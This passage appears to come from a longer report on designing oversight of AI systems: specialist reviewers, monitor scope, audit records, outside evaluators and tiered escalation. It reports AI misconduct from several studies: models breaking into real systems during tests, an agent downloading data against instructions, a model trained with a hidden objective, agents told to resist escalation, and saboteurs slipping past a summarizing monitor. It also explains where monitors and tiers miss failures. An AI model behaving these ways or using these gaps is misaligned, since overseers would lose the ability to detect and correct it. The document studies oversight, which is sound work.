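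## Giving overseers different questions and different information

Specialization, which gives some overseers a different question or different evidence, can sometimes catch failures that every overseer would otherwise miss, and that better pooling therefore can't recover. In the example of the 1,000 transcripts, three general reviewers catch 32.2 of the 35 failures they can see and none of the 15 they can't. A fourth would add about 1.6. Suppose the organization instead hires a specialist to read the log that the others never open, and this person catches half of the 15 invisible failures and none of the visible ones, adding 7.5. If the specialist also wrongly flags 5% of the sound transcripts, either hire produces about 41 new false alarms, or about 26 for each failure the fourth general reviewer adds and five for each one the specialist adds.

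Specialists have diminishing returns too, and on a fixed budget each one takes a general reviewer's place.

| Four reviewers | Visible failures caught | Invisible failures caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 general | 33.8 | 0 | 33.8 |
| 3 general, 1 specialist | 32.2 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| 2 general, 2 specialists | 28.6 | 11.3 | 39.8 |
| 1 general, 3 specialists | 20.0 | 13.1 | 33.1 |

Some overlap between reviewers is worth keeping, since one general reviewer and three specialists catch slightly less than four general reviewers do.

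This assumes that the organization knows where to send the specialist. It has to suspect that the missing evidence is in the log rather than, for example, the training data, and have a rough idea of how much is there. A specialist who catches half of the failures the log reveals is a better hire than a fourth general reviewer if the log reveals more than about three. If the organization thinks the log reveals either 15 failures or none, the specialist is the better choice as long as the chance of 15 is above 21%. Reading logs may also be slow, and at the same wages, the advantage disappears if the specialist needs about five times as long per transcript.

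Failures that outsiders exposed and planted failures that every reviewer missed are good clues to where a blind spot is. A small trial can then test a guess about where it is. If the specialist reads 200 randomly chosen transcripts with the log open, they have about a four in five chance of catching at least one of the invisible failures. Mixing different AI models, which helped in some of the searches described earlier, requires less foresight, but it depends on the models happening to have different blind spots.

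### Rearranging reviewers without changing their task

Many proposals for better software inspection change the number of reviewers or the order of their work, but give every reviewer the same question. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested several of these proposals at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for telephone switch programmers. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned an arrangement to each of 88 inspections and drew the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Reviewers first searched the code alone and then met. None had a checklist or a technical role such as tester.

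Each inspection used one or two teams, each with one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, the code's author either fixed the first team's findings before the second team started or waited until both had finished. The table compares defects found per line of code, and "no difference" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

| Arrangement | Inspections | Defects found |
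|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7 | Fewer than two or four reviewers |
| Two reviewers | 26 | No difference from four |
| Four reviewers (the usual practice) | 13 | No difference from two |
| Two teams of one, no repair in between | 18 | No difference from one team of two |
| Two teams of two, no repair in between | 15 | No difference from one team of four |
| Two teams of one, with repair | 5 | No difference from the same teams without repair |
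| Two teams of two, with repair | 4 | No difference from inspections without repair in the same months |

The abstract reports no significant effect of any treatment, but lone reviewers did do worse. Timing doesn't explain that result, because the researchers used lone reviewers only in the first few months, when inspections found more defects than they did later, which should have made the job easier. The same timing made repair look better than it was. Inspections by two teams of two found more defects with repair than without it over the whole experiment, but not when the researchers compared inspections from the same period.

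Repair between sessions clearly lengthened the process. With two teams of two, the median wait from requesting an inspection to the end of the meetings was 20 working days, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements. Some developers said this disrupted their schedules the most, because they had to set aside time for repairs they would normally have fitted into slow periods. Adding reviewers did not lengthen the wait, but it took more hours of work. Porter and colleagues suggest that cutting the usual team from four reviewers to two could save considerable effort without reducing the number of defects found.

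Teams of four reviewers found no more defects than pairs, which is puzzling. The median overlap between reviewers' finds was zero in both team sizes, and individuals found about as many defects in teams of four as in pairs, so a team of four should have brought roughly twice as many defects to its meeting. Porter and colleagues point out that larger teams rejected more of what their members had found, possibly including some real defects. Chance could also explain the result, because results varied widely within each arrangement, and the lack of a significant difference between 26 inspections and 13 doesn't show that the two sizes are equally good.

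The lack of overlap also ruled out a capture-recapture estimate of how many defects remained, so the experiment shows how many defects each arrangement found but not what share of all defects that was.

*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) fitted statistical models to the same 88 inspections to find what explained the variation in defects found. The code's length, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation. The structure of the inspection mattered much less. The paper concludes that better techniques for detecting defects, rather than better structures, will improve inspections.

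The analysis doesn't fully support that conclusion. The length of the code and its place in the compiler probably affected how many defects the code had, as well as how well people found them. One programmer also wrote 17 of the 19 pieces of code in the part with the fewest reported defects, so the model can't separate the effect of the part from the effect of the programmer. The effect of the two reviewers is better evidence that the choice of reviewer matters, but it doesn't identify a technique that others could learn.

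The reviewers also differed in what they reported. Some raised few issues, while others raised many that the meeting rejected. The compiler's own developers raised more issues than outsiders did, but a very high share concerned style and maintenance, perhaps because they cared more about long-term upkeep. Reviewers had no instructions about what to look for, so they partly chose their own questions. Only 13% of the issues they wrote down while reading alone were defects that affected how the program ran. Porter and colleagues suggest leaving much of the rest to automated tools, which would be a simple form of specialization.

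### Telling each reviewer what to look for

Porter, Votta and Basili had already tested instructions of this kind in a 1995 experiment in which graduate students inspected software specifications. In some teams, each member received a procedure for finding a different class of fault, such as inconsistent data types or missing functions. These students detected about 35% more faults than students who used a general checklist or no set method. Students with the checklist did no better than those with no method.

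Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the experiment in 1997 with materials from the original researchers and found no evidence that the procedures helped. They thought differences in their students' skills and background might partly explain this result.

Perspective-based reading gives each reviewer a different viewpoint rather than a different class of fault to look for. One reads a specification as a designer and sketches a design from it, another reads it as a tester and writes test cases, and another reads it as a user and works through how to operate the system. A tester who can't write a test for a requirement has probably found something vague or missing. In 1996, Basili and colleagues reported two trials in which NASA developers used both this method and their usual one. Wherever the difference was statistically significant, perspective-based reading did better, although it helped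 more with generic practice documents than with NASA's own. The researchers formed "teams" by combining individual results, so the trials do not show what real teams would have reported after a meeting.

The method can work for two separate reasons. Reviewers have to read closely to build a design or a test, which should help even if they all take the same viewpoint. Different viewpoints might also lead reviewers to different defects, and specialization can uncover a blind spot only if they do.

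Regnell, Runeson and Thelin tested the second explanation in 2000 by dividing 30 students equally among the user, tester and designer viewpoints. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones, so combining viewpoints might be no better than having several people share one. But in 2001, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich reported three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Teams reading code from different perspectives found more distinct defects than teams using checklists, and spent less effort per defect. That result could come from closer reading, more variety, or both.

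The evidence for assigning questions is mixed, and it is weakest for the claim that different questions expose different failures. In the study by Regnell and colleagues, the user, the tester and the designer all had the same document, whereas in the transcript example the specialist opens a log that the general reviewers never see.

### One run, many runs and the system around them

Overseers can also specialize by how much of a system they examine. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested automatic monitors with three scopes on an AI system that checks company accounts. Within-run monitors examined the documents processed in a single run. Cross-run monitors compared each run with all the others. A structural monitor checked whether every document that entered the system reached the later stages.

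The researchers generated ten documents, such as invoices and bank statements, for each of 120 fictional companies. For 100 of the companies, they also made a version with one planted error, such as a wrong total, which gave 220 runs in all. The system had two known faults. It read every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents received nothing to compare.

| Scope of the monitor | Findings in 220 runs | Pattern | What the monitors picked up |
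|---|---|---|---|
| Within one run | 10,136 | About 46 in every run | Mostly data that didn't fit the invoice template |
| Across runs | 97 | In 41% of runs | Unusually incomplete data or odd timing |
| System structure | 220 | Exactly one in every run | Documents that seemed to have gone missing |

Boston and colleagues conclude that a monitor's scope determines the type of failure it finds. This is plausible, but several details weaken the evidence. The structural monitor's 220 findings all came from a quirk of the simulation, which counted hidden files created by a Mac as documents and so set the expected number at 20 per run instead of 10. Of the 97 cross-run findings, 74 came from a timing monitor that the researchers list as within-run. They also stress that 24% of the cross-run findings were critical, but they had given each monitor a suggested severity in advance, and all 23 critical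 findings came from the one cross-run monitor rated critical.

None of the monitors distinguished runs with planted errors from clean runs for the same companies. The system's faulty invoice template caused the same complaints whether or not a document contained a planted error, so the monitors shared a blind spot. Adding more monitors of the same documents would not have helped until somebody fixed the template.

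The template is the best example of why scope matters. Someone reading a single run would see 46 small problems in particular documents. Only an overseer who compares runs can see that the count is nearly identical in all 220, which suggests a single fault in the system.

Overseers also miss failures in runs they never receive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed a model could have been online. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet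 access, and these contained the fourth case. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August 2026 while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

A second reviewer of the original 141,000 transcripts could not have found the case in the set that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many, and found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. That result is reassuring, but adding the overlooked set had been more useful. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so someone who checked the tests' network settings, instead of reading what the models did in them, might have found the common cause sooner.

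### Access to the records behind a result

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much an overseer gains from seeing how an AI system reached its results. DiscoveryAgent is an AI system that carries out long research projects and records every step, including its queries, its code and its component agents' reports. An audit agent, a separate AI model with access to these records, can answer questions about the project or rerun parts of it.

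In one experiment, researchers took 50 claims that DiscoveryAgent had made about its work on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims to alter. An AI auditor then tried to identify the false claims. Its F1 score combines the share of false claims it found with the share of the claims it flagged that were actually false, and a perfect score is 1. An auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 0.965 when it had the full records and 0.268 when it had only the written report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably missed most of the false claims when it had nothing to compare them with.

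This is unusually clean evidence that information helps auditors, because the model and the altered claims stayed the same. But false statements about what the records contain are the kind of failure that the records can expose. If DiscoveryAgent had used a bad method and described it accurately, the report and the records would have agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Queen and colleagues note that the scores measure how well auditors find errors in the record of the research, not whether the science is right.

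Records also have to be usable. The researchers ran the same test on the output of two other AI research systems, and auditors with full access did worse. One altered report gave the share of stars with data in a particular colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the true figure was in a separate file that the obvious summary only pointed to. For the other system, someone had removed a warning that the same data was used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three audits missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

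Queen and colleagues also gave eight human reviewers an hour each to find planted errors in a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's projects. Four received the paper and the code, and the other four also received the research records and an audit agent.

| Average per person | Paper and code | Records and audit agent as well |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

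The group with only the paper and code reported 21 errors, one of which matched a planted error. The other group reported 33, of which 14 matched. Its remaining 19 reports aren't necessarily false alarms, because some may describe real flaws in the paper.

The fourteenfold difference is large even for such a small trial, but the trial doesn't show what caused it. The better-equipped group had both more information and an AI assistant to search it. A third group, with an AI assistant but only the paper and code, would have helped separate their effects. The experiment with AI auditors suggests that the records account for much of the gain, though a person could hardly have read them in an hour without help.

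Audits of the records also uncovered failures that nobody had planted. One audit agent traced suspicious predictions to a file of test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded against instructions, and identified the round of research when this happened. The researchers restored the project to its state before the download and continued with tighter controls. In another project, an audit showed that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated every gene beginning with "CD" as related. Recognizing this error took some knowledge of biology, so access to the records didn't remove the need for an expert.

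Access also seemed to determine which of four human teams found the hidden objective in a model from Anthropic. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. They searched the training data, provoked revealing behaviour from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more interpretable pieces. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed to identify the objective.

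One team's failure is weak evidence that access matters. If access had made no difference and exactly one of the four teams had failed for some other reason, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team with less access. The training data was also unusually revealing, because the researchers had taught the model about the reward models' biases through invented documents that described them. Any team that found those documents had a strong lead. If a model developed a bad objective by accident, its training data might not contain such a description, so access to the data would probably help less.

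### What outside evaluators learn from inside a company

Companies publish reports about the risks of their models, and any number of outsiders can read them. Extra readers add little if the public version leaves out the important evidence.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had a public version and a fuller internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, as the company had said, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think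 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The private material therefore changed the reviewers' view of the oversight but not their overall judgment of the risk. This matters for later models. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, that reassurance will weaken as the models improve, and keeping the risk low will depend more on monitoring.

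The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal report, so the reviewers saw only what Anthropic had chosen to write down. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review. Readers outside the company can't check the withheld examples or how representative they were.

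METR had much more information for a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

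*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an online commentary by Brinsa (2026), compares how the public and private versions of the report describe the speed-up. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that number, but outsiders could not have learned from it how close the number was to two.

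Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them company computers and a place to work, and it has no right to veto the publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review under the older terms and did not have this access.

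With closer access, evaluators can ask questions that a risk report does not address. But they may also come to rely on the same summaries and searches as the company's staff, and miss the same things. For example, if METR had worked only from the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic first searched, it would have missed the fourth break-in too.

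## Sorting cases into tiers and escalating the hard ones

Strong overseers usually cost too much to review every case. In a tiered arrangement, a cheaper overseer sees every case first, clears most of them and escalates the rest to a stronger overseer for a final decision. First-tier overseers may escalate a case when they notice something suspicious, are unsure of the verdict, consider the stakes too high or lack the skill to go further. Some arrangements also let the upper tier refuse a case and send it back.

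### What two tiers catch and cost

Suppose the first tier costs 1 unit per case and escalates 20% of all cases, including 90% of the failures. The second tier is an expert who costs 10 units per case and catches 80% of the failures they see. Then

detection rate = 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

cost per case = 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units

An expert who read everything would catch 80% of failures for 10 units per case. The table applies these figures to the 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain a failure, and assumes the expert wrongly flags 5% of the sound transcripts they read.

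| Arrangement | Transcripts the expert reads | Failures caught | Sound transcripts flagged | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reads everything | 1,000 | 40 | 47.5 | 10,000 |
| Two tiers | 200 | 36 | 7.8 | 3,000 |
| Expert reads a random sample | 300 | 12 | 14.3 | 3,000 |

The tiers catch three times as many failures as an expert working with the same budget but without a first tier. Having the expert read everything would catch four more failures than the tiers do, but would use 7,000 more units of the budget.

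The advantage depends on how selective the first tier is. Per unit of cost, the tiers catch

(share of failures escalated) / (first tier's cost ÷ expert's cost + share of cases escalated)

times as many failures as an expert reading at random, which here is 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 3. If the first tier had to escalate 80% of cases to include 90% of the failures, the ratio would fall to 1 and the organization would gain nothing from it.

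Multiplying the two rates assumes that the failures the first tier clears are as hard for the expert as the ones it escalates. The expert alone would miss ten of the 50 failures. If the first tier's five misses are all among those ten, the tiers catch 40, as many as the expert alone. If none of them are, the tiers catch 35. A first tier therefore does less harm when its errors correlate with the expert's, even though correlated errors make an extra judge on a panel less useful.

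An organization can also escalate more cases. Suppose it escalates 40% of cases, and these include 98% of the failures. The tiers would then catch 39.2 failures using 5,000 units. Each of the additional 3.2 failures would take 625 units, compared with an average of 83 for the first 36.

### Finding out what the first tier loses

Once the first tier clears a failure, nobody sees it again, and hiring a better expert can't bring it back. Each further tier that can clear cases loses some more. With another tier that escalates 90% of the failures it sees, detection falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. (Chains of models that oversee stronger models multiply their chances of success in the same way.)

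The expert's results don't reveal these losses, because they cover only escalated cases. The organization therefore has to send the expert a random sample of the cleared cases. In the example, 800 cleared transcripts contain five failures. Reading 100 of them adds 1,000 units, a third of the original total, and has only a 41% chance of finding at least one failure.

The sample becomes informative over time. After ten such batches, the expert has read 1,000 of 8,000 cleared transcripts and found about five failures. Multiplying by eight gives an estimated 40 failures that the expert would have caught but never saw, compared with the 360 they did catch. But with only five finds, the 95% interval runs from about 13 to 93. For known kinds of failure, the organization can check faster by planting some and seeing whether the first tier escalates them.

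### Escalating when the first judge is unsure

A system can also escalate a case when a judge has low confidence in its own verdict. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts meet a chosen standard. Their AI judges predicted which of two responses people would prefer. The cheapest model judged each pair first, and the pair moved to a stronger model if the current judge's confidence was below its threshold. If the last judge's confidence was also too low, the pair got no verdict.

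The researchers set the thresholds using a few hundred pairs that people had already labelled. They started with the strictest threshold and lowered it in steps. At each step they calculated an upper bound on how often the accepted verdicts would disagree with people, and they stopped before the bound exceeded the limit. For example, if the limit is 10%, a threshold with 12 disagreements among 200 accepted verdicts passes, because the rate is 6% and the 90% upper bound is about 9%. A threshold with 16 disagreements fails, because the bound is about 11% even though the rate is 8%.

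On real conversations with chatbots, the researchers aimed for 85% agreement with people. With the cautious bound, they reached that target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, compared with only 54% when they set GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone. When GPT-4 had to judge every pair, it agreed with people on about 78% of them.

The tiers reached the higher standard by leaving 37% of the pairs without a verdict, so someone else would have to judge those. The models were overconfident when asked directly, so Jung and colleagues had each judge imitate five human annotators and treated agreement among the imitations as confidence. This cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. Using a single imitation cost about two-thirds as much as asking GPT-4 and gave verdicts on 61% of pairs.

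An organization should limit the share of failures that the first tier clears, rather than set a minimum rate of agreement. When failures are rare, a first tier that cleared every transcript would still meet a 90% agreement standard. Measuring the share of failures cleared requires enough known failures among the labelled cases.

Newer first-tier judges give a confidence figure at almost no cost. Decision models, such as TypeSafe's Jev, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, paired Jev with GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per judgment. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested Jev and a similar model, pplx-decider, with Claude Opus as the stronger judge.

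| Test | Source | Cases escalated | Accuracy compared with the stronger judge alone | Cost compared with the stronger judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses from two benchmarks, Jev first | Li and colleagues | 31% | 0.9 points higher | 41% |
| Two new sets of harder pairs, Jev first | Li and colleagues | 74% | Equal | About 75% |
| Instruction-following, Jev first | *To Jev or Not to Jev* | 10% | 1 point lower | 15% |
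| Instruction-following, pplx-decider first | *To Jev or Not to Jev* | 17% | Equal | 21% |

The data from Li and colleagues show why these results are good. On the 3,744 cases where Jev was at least 90% confident, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106 cases, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and Jev 67.7%. The money spent on escalation therefore went to cases where the stronger judge was more accurate. In the second test, Jev alone was 14 points behind, so most cases had to be escalated and the saving was small.

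GPT-6 was an expensive baseline, though. GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much and was slightly more accurate across the study's public benchmarks, so an organization already using it would save much less than 59% by switching to the tiers.

Organizations also need to check thresholds on their own work. *To Jev or Not to Jev* set a threshold in advance, but on another benchmark Jev escalated nothing at that threshold. The paper recommends labelling a few hundred cases from the intended task. Li and colleagues found that about 100 could be enough if the threshold came from a cautious bound rather than a simple estimate. With 100 labels, using the bound cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

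### Errors that never move up

Escalation by confidence fails when the first judge is sure of a wrong answer. Li and colleagues found that when the worse of two responses was more elaborately written, 7.9% of the verdicts that the judge Jev gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate. When Jev had to spot false statements in general prose without a reference text, it was right 53.5% of the time, close to chance, but its average confidence was 91%.

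A stronger judge might not have corrected such errors anyway. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident on seven sets of graded essays, dialogues and answers. Three inexpensive language models judged the same cases and repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The figure would have been about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong answer 95% of the time.

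Some of Jev's confident errors may not be real errors. Among cases graded by several people, Jev made 72 confident errors, and the graders had disagreed with each other on 62 of those cases. But the language models mostly agreed with Jev on those 62 too, so escalating them would have changed little.

This overlap limits how accurate the tiers can be. They improve on using the upper tier alone only when the first tier keeps a case and gets it right, and the upper tier would have got it wrong. With Jev first and inexpensive language models above it, the tiers never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the thresholds with hindsight. In the main test, with thresholds chosen on separate cases, the tiers did worse than the best single judge on six of nine sets. However, they usually matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

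The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues used a much stronger upper tier, and many of their cases, such as logic puzzles, had answers that it could work out and Jev couldn't. Both studies found that the stronger judge tends to make the first judge's most confident mistakes too. If the upper tier is another language model, it may therefore approve the same failures again when it reads the random sample of cleared cases, so at least part of that sample should go to a person or to an overseer with different evidence.

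### Tiers of medical agents

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate arrangement, TAO, modelled on how nurses, physicians and specialists share work. One AI agent reads a medical case and decides which kinds of expertise it needs. Another assigns AI agents with that expertise to three tiers, placing at most three in the first, two in the second and one in the third.

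Each agent rates the risk from low to critical, gives its confidence and reasoning, and recommends whether to escalate the case. One recommendation to escalate is enough to propose moving the case to the next tier, which can accept it or return it with feedback. A final agent then reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the decision.

The researchers compared TAO with other methods on five healthcare safety tests. MedSafetyBench contains unethical medical requests. The red-teaming test uses realistic prompts designed to elicit unsafe or false answers, and SafetyBench has multiple-choice questions about health. In Medical Triage, the model must choose who should get care first under a given ethical principle, and MM-SafetyBench adds misleading images to harmful requests. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Higher scores are better.

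| Test | TAO | Debate among five agents | Majority vote of five agents | Best single-agent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench (out of 5) | 4.85 | 4.81 | 4.12 | 4.56 |
| Red-teaming | 64.6% | 60.6% | 54.4% | 57.9% |
| SafetyBench | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.2% | 91.3% |
| Medical Triage | 62.0% | 55.5% | 54.1% | 57.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 90.3% | 87.4% | 78.6% | 89.2% |

TAO came first on four of the five tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With OpenAI's o3, it came first on three and tied with debate on another. The paper defines the MedSafetyBench score as harmfulness, with lower scores safer, but treats higher scores as better in its results.

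The methods did not use equal amounts of computation. Voting and debate used five agents, while TAO used up to six, plus the agents that recruit, assign and decide, and its agents could talk to each other for several turns. The paper gives no cost figures for voting or debate. On a test sample with Gemini 2.0 Flash, TAO cost about 6.3 times as much as one direct answer, so a vote of five direct answers would probably have cost a little less than TAO.

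The comparison closest to equal cost is with MDAgents, which adapts its team of agents to the difficulty of the question. MDAgents cost nearly the same as TAO on that sample and scored lower on all five tests, by 10 points on two of them. Kim and colleagues also compared TAO with voting at equal numbers of agents on Medical Triage. TAO reached 68.6% with six agents, while voting levelled off at about 63%. But for each number of agents they plotted the best division into tiers they had found, which favours TAO, and the dataset has only 62 scenarios.

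Most of these tests also measure how well TAO itself answers a difficult request, not how many of another system's failures it catches, so they are indirect evidence about oversight.

Putting every agent in the same tier lowered the score on MedSafetyBench, and putting them all in the third tier lowered it most. TAO beat these single-tier versions by a little over 3%. In the main tests, though, all the tiers ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions, so a third-tier "expert" was no more capable than a first-tier generalist.

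Removing the three first-tier agents did the most damage, followed by removing the second tier and then the third. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the first tier is critical. They may be right, but removing the first tier also removed half of the agents, while removing the third removed only one.

A test with models of different strength is more convincing. Putting the strongest model in the first tier and weaker ones above it was almost as safe as using the strongest model in every tier. The opposite order, which is the usual way to save money, was less safe. This fits the arithmetic, since a strong upper tier can't catch failures that a weak first tier has already cleared. An organization should therefore test its first tier carefully before spending more on the experts above it.

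Six doctors also worked through 20 triage scenarios and reviewed TAO's decisions. TAO got eight right (40%) alone and 12 right (60%) with the doctors' feedback. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own. The feedback corrected four answers and made none worse. This is encouraging but could be due to chance. If feedback were equally likely to help or harm, all four changes would be improvements one time in 16.

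The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed human review, but hardly at all on how confident they were that TAO had dealt with the main risks. TAO asked for human review more often when its last agent was confident, mostly in cases it had rated as high or critical risk. High stakes triggered these requests, whereas Jev's cases moved up because of doubt.

### Handing up targets that are too hard

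In a search, a first tier can do the easy work on many targets and leave the hard ones to experts. Nosco, Marrero and colleagues tested this approach in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, working with 12 people from the US military's Cyber Command in November 2019. They formed two balanced teams of six. Each team used two strategies for four working days each, and the two teams used them in opposite orders.

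Under the depth-first strategy, the whole team studied two programs from OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. Under the breadth-first strategy, members could choose from about 1,000 OpenWrt packages. They were to pick targets they could finish in about two hours and give up quickly if they got stuck. Those who got stuck wrote down what they had learned and moved the target to a "journeyman" queue for someone more experienced.

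The main product was the fuzzing harness, a piece of code that feeds a fuzzer's inputs into part of a program. The researchers ran every harness three times for 24 hours each and counted the distinct bugs.

| Team and strategy | Harnesses | Bugs in each of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |
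| Team B, breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |

Both teams found more than ten times as many bugs when they worked broadly. Both approaches took about the same amount of human labour, but the breadth-first harnesses received five times as much computer time because there were five times as many of them. Each breadth-first harness also found about twice as many bugs. No single comparison met the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance, but the two teams' combined results did.

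The serious problem is that one strategy had about 1,000 targets and the other had two, both harder than average. A team with that many programs can collect the easiest bugs from each and never reach the stage where new bugs become rare. Nosco and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but argue that it supports their point, because real systems offer many targets and committing to one is a poor way to find bugs.

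This is a good argument for an organization that wants to find as many bugs as possible in a large collection of software. It is weaker for one that has to know whether a particular AI model is safe, because it can't learn that from bugs in easier systems. The second organization could still divide the model's tools, permissions and typical tasks into separate targets.

We also learn little from the experiment about the upper tier, because the bug counts don't separate targets a novice completed from those a more experienced person took over. Most of the gain may have come from having more targets and giving up sooner. The effect on novices is clearer. Under the depth-first strategy, they did useful background research at the start, then contributed much less for the rest of the week. All 12 participants thought breadth-first work was easier for a novice to contribute to, though it left them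 feeling less like part of a team.

### Summaries of summaries

Some failures are visible only across many cases, too many for any person to read. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could be an ordinary software test or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

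*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) described the company's solution. An AI model reduces each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a summary of a few hundred. A second step combines summaries, usually from a single user, into a report on the overall pattern of use, with a harm rating and references to typical interactions. The ratings determine which reports people read. If a reviewer agrees that the pattern looks harmful, they examine the interactions the report refers to and a random sample of the others.

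The first tier therefore both sorts and condenses the evidence. The monitor can then notice patterns and flag harms that nobody listed in advance. In one report, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions had not specifically covered. People rarely review unflagged conversations, because there are too many and reading them would raise privacy concerns.

When staff compared summaries with the original interactions, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. These high scores don't measure how often a summary leaves out a rare failure. If ten of 10,000 interactions are harmful and 200 summaries are incomplete, the incomplete summaries could cover all ten harmful interactions or none of them.

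The random samples don't settle this either, because reviewers drew them from users whose reports already looked bad. The samples help expose false alarms, but to find missed harms, the company would also need to sample users whose reports looked fine, which is the kind of reading the system is meant to avoid.

Later evidence suggests that the second summary is the weaker step. In Anthropic's saboteur test, the automated agent lost track of two of the three saboteurs at that step. A severe finding should therefore go straight to a person, along with the original record, instead of through a summary that may omit it for lack of space.

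### When tiers filter out bad news

Tiered systems can also let through failures that somebody has noticed. Kim and colleagues simulated this by adding agents to TAO that were told to favour low risk ratings, justify doing little and resist escalation. TAO's safety score fell as the number of these agents grew, but it stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems. Human reviewers could behave similarly if their managers judged them by how few cases they escalated, or if every escalation delayed a release.

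An upper tier can also block an escalation. TAO's second tier accepted 85% of the cases that the first wanted to escalate, and the third accepted 70% of those from the second. A case that both lower tiers wanted to escalate would therefore reach the top about 60% of the time. These rates don't show how many refusals were mistakes. As a safeguard, TAO's final agent reads the lower tiers' opinions even when an escalation fails. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the people leading the response in July did not know what another team had seen in May.

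Refused cases are a good place to look for missed failures. Suppose the expert in the 1,000-transcript example refuses a random 15% of escalations without reading them. The 30 refused transcripts would contain 6.75 failures on average, more than the five among all 800 that the first tier cleared. The detection rate would drop from 72% to 61%. Reading those 30 would use 300 units and recover 5.4 of the failures, while using the same amount on a random sample of the cleared transcripts would recover about 0.15.

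## Setting overseers against each other

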